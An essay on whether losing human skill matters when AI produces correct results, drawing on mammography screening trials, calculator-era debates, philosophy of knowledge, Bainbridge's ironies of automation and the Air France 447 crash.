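# Does it matter if people lose competence when AI gets the answers right?

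## The question and what it turns on

When an AI system takes over skilled work, the people who used to do it get less practice, and their skill may fade. People who join the trade later may never acquire it. Doctors, teachers and programmers argue about whether this matters if the AI does the work well. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much skill people lose and whether they can still catch the AI's mistakes, and partly about what the skill was good for.

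A hypothetical clinic screens women for breast cancer with an AI that reads scans more accurately than its doctors do. Of every 100 cancers, the AI finds 90, while the doctors reading alone find 80, with no difference in false alarms. The clinic hands most of the reading to the AI. The doctors then read fewer scans each year, and after some years they would find only 70 of the 100 on their own. The patients are still better off than before, because the clinic now finds 90 cancers instead of 80.

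The figures are illustrative, but the clinic is plausible. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the exams first. Radiologists had 44% fewer exams to read, and the programme found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether software can replace the second of the two people who read each mammogram. Both arrangements keep some human reading, so the imagined clinic goes further than either. The Swedish figures also don't show what the radiologists could do with the AI switched off. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The Danish Council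 on Ethics voiced the same fear in November 2026, according to *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026).

### The disputed inference

The disputed argument is that the loss of human competence is justified because the AI's answers are correct. This conclusion follows only if the answers will stay correct after the competence is gone, and if correct answers were all the competence was for. Someone can accept that the clinic's AI is excellent and still reject either condition. The argument therefore combines three questions that need separate answers.

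The clinic can check whether the results are correct now if it has ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answers. Here that record comes from biopsies and later diagnoses, and the clinic can score both the doctors and the AI against it. But if the AI finds 90 cancers in a hundred and the doctors find 80, it still matters which ten the AI misses. If the doctors would miss the same ten, their reading adds nothing. If they would catch eight of them, the doctors and the AI together could find 98, and a clinic that drops the human reading would miss eight cancers it could have found. Both situations are possible with the same two scores.

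The answer depends partly on whether the clinic's results stay correct. The clinic may buy a new scanner, start to see patients unlike those in the AI's training data, or lose its network connection for a day. Without the AI, its doctors now find 70 of every 100 cancers, where they once found 80. A slow decline in the AI's accuracy would be harder to deal with than an outage, because somebody has to notice it, and the obvious people to do so are the doctors who have stopped reading scans (a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation). Perhaps a second AI or a routine audit against biopsies could detect the decline instead. Much of the dispute is about whether that would be enough.

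Does anything besides correctness matter? If the AI were perfect and certain to remain so, some people would see nothing to regret in the loss of competence. Others would say that a doctor who can no longer see why a shadow on a scan is a tumour has lost something, even if no patient ever suffers for it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trainee doctor whose AI-written clinical note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain its reasoning. The note would have been just as good if the trainee had understood it. We can't learn from scoring the notes whether the missing understanding is a loss in itself or only a warning of bad notes to come.

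### Terms

Medical educators supplied much of the vocabulary. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes between losing a skill, failing to develop one and learning a wrong one. Psychologists contributed the term "cognitive offloading", which *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with calculators and satellite navigation.

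| Term | Meaning | Example from the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | The ability to do or judge a task well, without the AI's help unless stated otherwise | A doctor finds 80 of 100 cancers with the AI switched off |
| Understanding | Grasping why something is so, which a person shows by explaining it and by saying what would change if the facts were different | A doctor can say why a shadow looks malignant, and what would make it look harmless |
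| Deskilling | Losing a skill one had, through lack of practice | The same doctor, some years later, finds 70 |
| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the task from the start | A trainee who always sees the AI's marks first never learns to search a bare scan |
| Mis-skilling | Taking over the AI's errors as if they were knowledge | The AI regularly ignores one faint pattern, and a trainee comes to think the pattern harmless |
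| Cognitive offloading | Handing mental work to an outside aid | A doctor lets the software compare this year's scan with last year's |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag | A doctor passes over a visible tumour because the AI put no mark on it |

A clinic's ordinary results don show competence in this sense. Two doctors can reach the same decision with the AI's help while doing very different amounts of the thinking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) criticizes evaluations that score only the decision for this reason. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Scientific American that people who perform well with AI are "basically borrowing skills" from it. Finding out what they can do on their own requires testing them without the AI.

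People can also have either competence or understanding without the other. An experienced reader of scans may spot tumours reliably but struggle to explain how, while a retired one may be able to explain everything but be too slow to do the work.

Deskilling is one possible result of offloading. A doctor who offloads a measurement one day and does it by hand the next may lose no skill. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, which people learn by practice for particular tasks, from basic abilities such as working memory and attention. They expect skills that people offload completely to decline, as seems to have happened to some Polish colonoscopists. They think basic abilities are probably more robust, though nobody has yet followed people through decades of offloading.

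Automation bias is different from a loss of skill, because even a highly skilled doctor can defer to a wrong answer or relax because no alert appeared. More practice might therefore restore a faded skill without reducing the deference. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes another problem that practice wouldn't help with, in which doctors keep their skill but medicine redraws the disease categories they learned it on.

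### One person's loss and a profession's

A doctor who loses the ability to read scans can pass hard cases to a colleague, or relearn the skill from that colleague over a few months. If doctors at every clinic have lost it too, nobody can take her hard cases, teach her, or independently check the AI's reading in a doubtful case.

A profession can reach that point without any of its members getting worse, if the skilled ones retire and trainees never learn the skills. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) warns of a generation of clinicians less prepared to work without AI. A study that tests the same doctors before and after they get an AI would miss this kind of loss. A single workplace can also lose skills. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had relied on an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade, and found that they had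 forgotten several routine tasks when the system was removed. This was a serious problem for their employer, though the profession presumably still had people who remembered how to do those tasks.

Sometimes a profession loses a skill and little harm seems to follow. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, used to worry that younger colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, they don't need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications too. This is one surgeon's memory, and he does not say the newer techniques can handle every complication. Still, it is a fair example of a loss that looked dangerous until better technology made the skill much less important.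 The technology took years to catch up, though, and the old skill was still worth having in the meantime.

### Two older disputes

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who shows his inventions to King Thamus and recommends writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus responds with two objections that have become classic. He says that people who rely on written marks will stop exercising their memories and grow forgetful, and that they will read a great deal without instruction and so seem to know things that they don't. The first objection is a prediction of deskilling. The second concerns understanding, and it could hold even if every book were accurate. A few lines later, when Phaedrus grumbles that Socrates makes up his Egyptian stories, Socrates replies that people in earlier times would listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth.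 His reply is close to the opposite view, that only the correctness of an answer counts.

Thamus was probably right that people who write things down memorise less, so the success of writing is a poor reason to mock anyone who worries about a new tool. Almost nobody wants to give up writing now, but the later generations who decided the exchange was a good one were readers who had never had the older skill. The story is good evidence that the worry is old and that a society can flourish while letting a skill decline, but it doesn't help us decide which exchanges are good. The comparison with the clinic is also loose, because a book stores what somebody has already worked out and leaves the reader to apply it, whereas the clinic's AI makes the judgement about this patient's scan.

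The calculator dispute of the 1970s left better evidence. In 1974 the American journal The Mathematics Teacher polled a preliminary sample of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople, and published the results as *Computational Skill Is Passe*. Of those who answered, 84% thought speed and accuracy in arithmetic were still essential for many workers and consumers, and 72% opposed giving every seventh-grade student a calculator. Yet 96% agreed that calculators would let classes take on more realistic problems. The comments printed with the results resemble the present argument about AI. One respondent thought cheap calculators had almost eliminated the need for computational skill. Another wrote that "One always needs to check mechanical contrivances." A third believed that people get a feel for mathematical theory by working through arithmetical examples, and a fourth thought quick mental estimation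 was now the most important ability.

Official advice moved faster than that poll suggests. According to Hack Education (2015), in 1975 a national advisory committee recommended calculators for class work and exams from eighth grade up, and in 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics extended the recommendation to all grades. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 studies and concluded that students who used calculators alongside traditional teaching got better at arithmetic with paper and pencil. The exception was Grade 4, where sustained use appeared to harm basic skills. A later review of international research, reported in the education magazine Tes, also found that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic, but advised against daily use in primary school.

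People now cite this record as proof that such fears are baseless, but the students used calculators "alongside traditional teaching", and schools went on teaching arithmetic. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the calculator fears unfounded and likewise credits education systems, which adapted to preserve core competencies. The studies therefore support the claim that people can use a machine without losing the skill. They don't show that losing it is harmless, because on the whole the students hadn't lost it, unlike the clinic's doctors.

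The historian Everill (2025) also warns, in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, that once a technology has survived, it is easy to assume its critics had no case. In Everill's account, calculators became established in classrooms partly because teachers wanted a limited device that would not keep changing, and one popular graphing model has barely changed since 2004. AI systems change from month to month, and they are used for interpretation and judgement as well as computation.

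Even with calculators, wrong answers remain a problem. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator rigged to add 15% to some results. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it showed 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it on that problem re-entered the calculation or overrode the answer. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did. Students with a better grasp of numbers were more likely to be suspicious, which suggests that competence helps, but this was only a correlation.

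### Four views

People who hold the outcome view think we should judge work only by whether its results are correct, so to them the doctors' decline from 80 to 70 matters only if it makes the clinic's results worse. Blackstone comes close to this view in a reply to two radiologists who want AI for their paperwork but not their reading: "paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did."

On the oversight view, people must stay competent because someone has to catch the AI's errors and take over when it fails. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, accepts handing over repetitive tasks, but says people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise when the AI is wrong.

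On the understanding view, human understanding and skill have value beyond the correct answers they produce. The doctors' decline could then be a loss even if the AI never made a mistake.

On the selective view, people may give up some skills to AI but should keep others. The physician Grover asks which skills medical schools should let go, which they should maintain at a baseline for safety, and which new ones they should add for overseeing the AI.

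The outcome and oversight views overlap. If someone who holds the outcome view became convinced that the clinic's results would get worse without skilled doctors, they would want to keep the doctors in practice, for the same reason as someone who holds the oversight view. The two disagree mainly about whether results would get worse, and evidence could change either one's mind. But the number of cancers found would not settle their disagreement with someone who values the doctors' understanding for its own sake.

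## The case that only correct results matter

Someone who thinks the clinic's doctors have lost nothing worth keeping could set out the reasoning like this:

1. People read scans in order to find cancers, and most skilled work likewise exists for its result.
2. The AI gets the result right at least as often as the people did.
3. The skill was valuable only as a means to that result.
4. So losing the skill is no loss.

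The argument holds only if results stay correct after people lose the skill, a condition it leaves out. People may still need the skill in case AI fails, just as a hospital with a reliable mains supply keeps a generator in case of a power cut.

The claim that skill was only ever a means also has a strong and a modest form. In the strong form, which is the outcome view proper, skill has no value of its own. In the modest form it has some, but better results are worth more. People who hold either form would advise the clinic to switch to the AI, because ten more women in every hundred with cancer would get an early diagnosis, and that is a lot to give up to preserve the doctors' skill. They would disagree if the AI and the doctors each found 80 cancers in a hundred at the same price. The clinic could then switch without losing anything of value on the strong form, but on the modest form it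 shouldn't, because the doctors would lose skill for no gain. The modest form is easier to believe, but it makes the conclusion depend on how much better the AI is.

### What counts as the result

Some work is meant partly to benefit the person doing it. A teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that the student will learn from writing it. If an AI writes the essay, the exercise has failed, even if the essay is flawless. A defender of the outcome view can answer that the result here is an educated student, and that we want educated students because of the work they will do later. That answer is consistent, but if AI can do the later work too, there is no longer a reason to set the essay, unless education is worth something apart from its uses.

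Another difficulty for the outcome view is that medical decisions often have no single right answer. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine software that warns of a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. Even an accurate warning doesn't settle how much overtreatment is worth accepting to avoid one untreated infection. The outcome view therefore fits best where later facts show who was right, as a biopsy does for a suspicious scan.

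### Whether the AI gets it right

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial described earlier, is some of the best evidence that AI can improve results while people do less of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews its three published analyses. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. An earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups.

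Finding more cancers is useful only if those cancers needed to be found, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The AI-supported rate was non-inferior, meaning no worse by the trial's standard, but the trial did not show that it was better. Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how much the extra detection improved women's health.

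Radiologists also stayed involved throughout. The software sorted the exams by risk and marked suspicious areas, and in most cases one radiologist then read the exam instead of two. MASAI therefore compared skilled readers with AI to skilled readers without it. It provides strong evidence that a screening programme can hand over a good deal of reading to AI, but almost none about what happens when the remaining readers are no longer skilled.

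A trial of screening for diabetic eye disease came closer to handing the whole task to AI. Sánchez reports that an autonomous system examined 900 people with diabetes, and no specialist reviewed the images at the point of care. The system detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Tanner describes a Harvard-led study of harder diagnostic work, in which o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model much weaker than current ones, matched or beat well-trained physicians at emergency triage and case management.

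The usual objection is that test scores don't carry over to real use. Sánchez cites a sepsis-warning model, already in use in hospitals, that scored 0.63 in an independent evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a BMJ Future Health column (2026), the doctor Helen Salisbury contrasts ChatGPT's score of more than 95% on the US medical licensing exam with a study in which chatbots talking to real people reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases. The 35% is a poor guide to what the newest models can do, but passing an exam is still different from helping a confused patient. That difference isn't much of an argument against the outcome view, though, because someone who cares only about results has every reason to measure them in real patients.

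A doctor's story in the New Statesman (2025) raises an objection that is harder to answer with a better test. The needle count in an operating theatre came up short, and the doctor found the missing needle in a basin of blood and saline. The doctor argues that an AI would not have noticed how furiously a nurse had opened the suture pack, or understood the significance of a kiss in the parking garage. This is only one story, and doctors are less likely to write about needles they failed to find. But an accuracy score covers a task that somebody defined in advance, and nobody had defined the problem this doctor dealt with. The clinic's figure of 90 in 100 would leave out anything useful its doctors notice while looking for something else.

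### The road to Larissa

Plato gave the best-known example of why someone might think a skill has no value beyond its results, though he did not accept that conclusion. In the *Meno*, Socrates compares two guides to the city of Larissa. One knows the road, while the other has never travelled it and has only "a true opinion about which way was the right way", in the translation quoted in Rebus Community's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*. Both will get a traveller to Larissa, so it is hard to see what the knowledge adds.

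According to *The Value of Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato thought knowledge was better than true opinion because it is more stable. He compares it to the statues of Daedalus when they are tethered and can't run away. When the road seems to bend the wrong way, a guide who knows it keeps going, while one who only has a correct opinion may lose confidence and turn back. This is a good reason to want knowledge, but the reason is that knowledge helps the traveller arrive. A defender of the outcome view can accept it and point out that a driver with satellite navigation gets a new instruction at every bend, so as long as the signal holds, she doesn't need that confidence herself.

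Process reliabilism, a modern theory of knowledge associated mainly with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, seems to further support the outcome view. In its simplest version, a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields true beliefs most of the time. The believer need not understand the process. Someone who sees a bird in a tree knows it is there without knowing how eyes work. By the same reasoning, a doctor who accepts a correct reading from a reliable AI may know that the patient has a tumour, even if she could never have found it herself. If so, she would lose a skill by relying on the AI, but she would still know the diagnosis.

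What the process is reliable for matters a good deal. In MASAI's interim analysis, the AI-supported programme called back 2.2% of the women screened and found cancer in about 0.6%, so fewer than three in ten of those called back had the disease. It was reasonable to believe that a woman who was called back should have more tests, but the belief that she had cancer would have been wrong most of the time. Critics of reliabilism raise a related difficulty called the generality problem. We can describe the process that produces any belief broadly or narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description. The clinic's AI might be excellent on scans in general and bad on scans from one new machine. The clinic has to decide which figure to go by before it stops training readers, even if philosophers can leave the question open.

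### Good coffee from a bad machine

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's coffee example is the most direct support for the claim that skill is only a means. A good cup of coffee from a machine that nearly always makes good coffee is no better than an equally good cup from one that rarely does. We value the reliable machine because it tends to make good coffee, but that tendency adds no value to a cup that is already good. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the product swamps the value of the process. If diagnoses are like coffee, a correct diagnosis from a skilled doctor is worth no more than the same diagnosis from an AI or a lucky guess.

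Zagzebski meant the example as an objection to reliabilism. She thinks knowledge is worth more than true belief, so a theory that can't explain the difference must have left something out. She suggests that knowing is more like an act than a cup of coffee, since we judge an act partly by its motive. People who hold the outcome view instead accept that knowledge is worth no more than true belief.

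The coffee example also supports the outcome view less than it first appears to, because it concerns a cup that has already been made. Reliability still matters to anyone choosing which machine to buy. Similarly, a clinic deciding whether to let a skill go is deciding about the next ten thousand scans, not about a diagnosis it already knows to be right. At most, the example shows that a doctor's skill adds nothing to a correct answer once it has been given, which is no reason to be indifferent about who will be able to produce correct answers next year.

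Other philosophers reject the principle behind the example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that if reliability adds nothing to a true belief, then by the same logic it adds nothing to a false one. Every belief is either true or false, so good reasoning would never improve any belief. That seems wrong, because a doctor who reasons carefully from misleading test results to a wrong diagnosis has surely done better than one who tossed a coin. Some philosophers, however, dispute that the same logic applies to false beliefs.

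Another reply is that people value some things for their own sake because of where they came from. Princess Diana's dress is worth more than a perfect copy, and a correct diagnosis might similarly be worth more because a skilled person reached it. The dress example is enough to refute the claim that a product's origin can never matter, but it doesn't show that the origin of a diagnosis does. Few patients would pay more for an equally correct diagnosis because of how it was reached. Whether there is a stronger case for valuing understanding in this way is a separate question.

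### Accurate tools that nobody can explain

Medical ethicists have debated this question in practice over "black box" systems, whose inner workings nobody can follow. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that where medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, accuracy should count for more than explanation. Medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials showed it was false. London points out that an experienced doctor's judgement is also partly a black box, and is harder to test than software. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate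 models a "lethal prejudice", unless some other benefit makes up for the harm to patients.

London also discusses a case that critics of black boxes often cite. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. London replies that the network was right about who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. He therefore argues that hospitals should test each system on the exact task they want it for, and keep auditing it afterwards. This is sensible advice, but only people who knew that asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia found the result suspicious.

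Durán and Jongsma defend opaque systems on reliabilist grounds. They doubt that explanation software solves the problem, because a program that shows how another program reached its answer is also opaque and would itself need explaining. They think doctors can trust a system on four kinds of evidence: tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that its results aren't an artefact of how the model was built, a track record in use, and expert judgement. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses does well on all four, a doctor has good reason to believe the dose is right without following the calculation. But they don't think this is enough reason to give the dose, because that decision also involves the patient's values and the kind of choice that arises with the premature baby.

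London, Durán and Jongsma defend a narrower claim than the outcome view. They argue that doctors may use tools whose inner workings nobody can see. A doctor who uses such a tool can still be able to read a scan or work out a dose. Durán and Jongsma mention that hospitals might outsource decisions to algorithms and fail to train their staff, which would make the health system less resilient, but they put this possibility outside the scope of their paper. They also want to keep people involved in decisions. Expert judgement is one of their four grounds for trusting a system, so those grounds weaken as experts lose their skill.

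Even the narrower claim is controversial. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the reasoning compelling but still saw "reasons for fear". Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* says the commentators' most prominent worry was whether reliability is a good substitute for transparency. A later review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Autonomous systems would leave doctors with the least practice.

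### Who pays for the doctors' practice

The moral argument for the outcome view is simpler than the philosophical one and probably persuades more people. Suppose the clinic keeps its doctors sharp by having them read one scan in five without the AI. Even if they still find 80 cancers in a hundred on their own, the clinic will find 88 overall instead of 90. Two in every hundred women with cancer will be diagnosed later so that the doctors can stay in practice, and probably nobody will have asked the women.

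Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, makes the general version of this argument. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, she starts with the harm medicine already does, putting deaths from medical error in the United States at more than a quarter of a million a year (estimates vary widely), about a third of them from misdiagnosis. Chatbots make errors too, she writes, "but the question is, who or what makes fewer mistakes?" She told the medical news site Medscape, in remarks that Pakenham-Walsh (2025) reposted in *Dr Bot*, that "some degree of deskilling is inevitable, and that's not necessarily a bad thing". If AI becomes consistently better at certain technical skills, she added, making doctors keep doing those tasks "just to preserve expertise could actually harm patients."

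Blease's position is closer to the modest form of the argument than to the strong one. She limits her claim to technical skills at which AI is *consistently* better, and she wants doctors to find a "judicious sweet-spot in critical engagement" with it, which requires some relevant competence. She also thinks that doctors' mistakes with AI at present are mostly overriding it when it is more accurate than they are, rather than relying on it too much.

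The harm to patients is a serious objection to practising on them, but medicine already accepts some of it for the sake of training. Hospitals let new surgeons operate under supervision, despite some extra risk, because patients in ten years' time will need surgeons. By that standard, some harm today could be acceptable if future patients will need doctors who can read scans, but the two sides disagree about whether they will.

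The clinic could also avoid most of the harm. Its doctors could read each practice scan before the AI does, or practice on old scans whose biopsy results are on file. No patient would then lose the benefit of the AI, but the practice would take up doctors' time. Theo Zanos, who heads the AI division at the New York health system Northwell, told the conference that Tanner covered that "today we are lacking radiologists more than ever." An hour of practice might delay somebody else's scan by an hour. Still, this is much less harmful than missing cancers on purpose, so Blease's argument has less force against it.

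### Experts and notebooks

People already rely on many judgements they can't check. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that somebody else does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Patients rely on their doctors in the same way. If it is rational for a patient to defer to a radiologist whose reading she can't assess, it seems odd to forbid the radiologist to defer to a system with a better record.

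The comparison holds for one person deferring, but it weakens as more people defer. In Hardwig's cases, the chain of deference ends with people who have the evidence and can follow it. Colleagues who knew the same part of the work could at least question each of the 99 physicists. If every radiologist defers to the AI, the chain ends with the AI's record of past success. That record may be excellent evidence, but it is about earlier scans, and nobody at the end of the chain can look at the current scan and say what is wrong with it.

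A bolder argument is that the doctors haven't become less competent. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so his memory includes the notebook. By the same reasoning, a doctor who always works with the AI might have a competence that includes the AI. Together they find 90 cancers in a hundred, and testing her without it would be like testing Otto without his notebook. Writing about generative AI in 2025, Clark argued that human minds have always been hybrids of brain and tool, and that people need to get better at judging when to trust the new tools.

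If this is right, it is a mistake to treat unaided performance as the doctor's real ability, and much of the worry about deskilling rests on that mistake. But Clark and Chalmers set demanding conditions. Otto's notebook is always with him, he trusts it without a second thought, and he wrote the entries himself because he had once believed them. The clinic's AI belongs to a company that can change it overnight, and the doctor never held the beliefs it supplies. Trusting the AI without a second thought is also close to automation bias. And calling the doctor and the AI competent as a pair doesn't help patients on the day the network goes down and the doctor finds only 70 cancers.

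### Skills that nobody misses

The argument's last step is that a skill stops mattering once a tool does it better, and this is sometimes true. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, learned to count white blood cells by eye under a microscope, which a machine now does. He says in *AI Eroding Cognitive Skills in Doctors* (2025) that nobody asks whether doctors have become worse at counting them. The example works partly because the task is so narrow. A laboratory can check the machine against samples with known counts, technicians can still look at an odd sample under a microscope, and doctors still interpret abnormal counts, which takes medical training. Shah doesn't want AI to start with diagnosis, which he considers one of the hardest tasks.

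Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, predict a similar change on a larger scale. Citing calculators, they expect doctors to move up to more demanding tasks as AI takes over routine ones, replacing old skills with better ones. One of the new jobs they list is managing and validating the AI systems, which they say will require deep medical knowledge and an understanding of how the systems fail. Today's doctors acquired that knowledge by doing the routine work, so trainees who never did it would be poorly prepared for the new jobs. Oettl and colleagues regard never-skilling as a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

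## The case that people must be able to catch the AI's errors

Someone who cares only about correct results can still want the clinic's doctors to keep reading scans. The oversight view doesn't require skill to be valuable in itself. Its supporters think results will stay correct over the years only if competent people can catch the AI's mistakes and take over when it fails. Their argument has four premises:

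1. The AI will sometimes make mistakes, and it will sometimes be unavailable.
2. Only competent people will catch some of those mistakes.
3. People lose competence when they don't practise.
4. An AI reliable enough to do the work takes the practice away.

If all four are true, a clinic that hands its reading over to an AI and makes no other arrangements will slowly lose its ability to cope with the AI's failures, and its staff may not notice until the AI fails.

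It is hard to dispute that AI will sometimes fail. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, mention power cuts, accuracy that drifts over time and faults in unexpected situations. Organisations also abandon AI systems permanently. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists vendors pulling out, regulators stepping in and public backlash among the reasons, and argues that removing an AI does not bring back the human skill it displaced. The argument is mostly conceptual. Frimpong discusses a hiring tool that Amazon dropped, but concedes that nobody has published a verified account of the tool's effect on recruiters' judgement.

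The claim that only people will catch some mistakes is more doubtful, and most of the argument depends on it. In the clinic, the argument holds only if skilled doctors would catch some of the cancers that the AI misses. Otherwise their skill is useful only when the AI is down, and a mammogram can usually wait a day. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between "handover", taking over from a system that has failed, and "error detection", spotting a wrong output from a system that seems to be working. A doctor who is good at one might be poor at the other.

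The premises are also in tension, since daily mistakes by the AI would keep the doctors in practice and on their guard. If it never made mistakes, they would have nothing to catch. The argument works best for an AI whose mistakes are rare, serious and hard to see.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk systems, on the assumption that they can catch the systems' errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

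### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes the skill it depends on. Bainbridge wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. She begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with automation, but leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

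Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the output goes there smoothly. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner. When she does take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so she needs more skill than usual.

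She also needs to know how the plant behaves. People remember best what they use often, and they learn this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Even an operator with both kinds of skill has to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

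Watching for errors is also hard. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and Bainbridge asks "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

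Bainbridge's most troubling point is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and now wants the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't redo the calculations in time, so can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear what to base that on if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It is a problem for both the oversight view and its opponents, because practice alone wouldn't solve it. The clinic's doctors are in a better position, but only if they can see some of the cancers that the AI misses.

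Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Because simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper explains why skill should fade, but it doesn't measure how fast it fades or how many accidents result.

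### Air France 447

People who make this argument often cite Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, shows that the emergency lasted less than four and a half minutes.

The captain was resting and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilots need to put the nose down to recover. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. Within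 a minute it had left the range in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't recognise the stall either.

The accident shows that thousands of hours in a cockpit don't guarantee competence when the automation stops. The two copilots had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, but neither had been trained in flight at high altitude to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they knew the warning was coming.

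The accident is weaker evidence that skill fades. The BEA thought training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills, so some fading may have contributed. But its main finding about skill was that the copilots had never had the relevant training, which is closer to never learning a skill than to losing one.

The pilots also received misleading signals, as a better-trained crew would have. No message warned that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system treated its data as invalid, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action set off the alarm.

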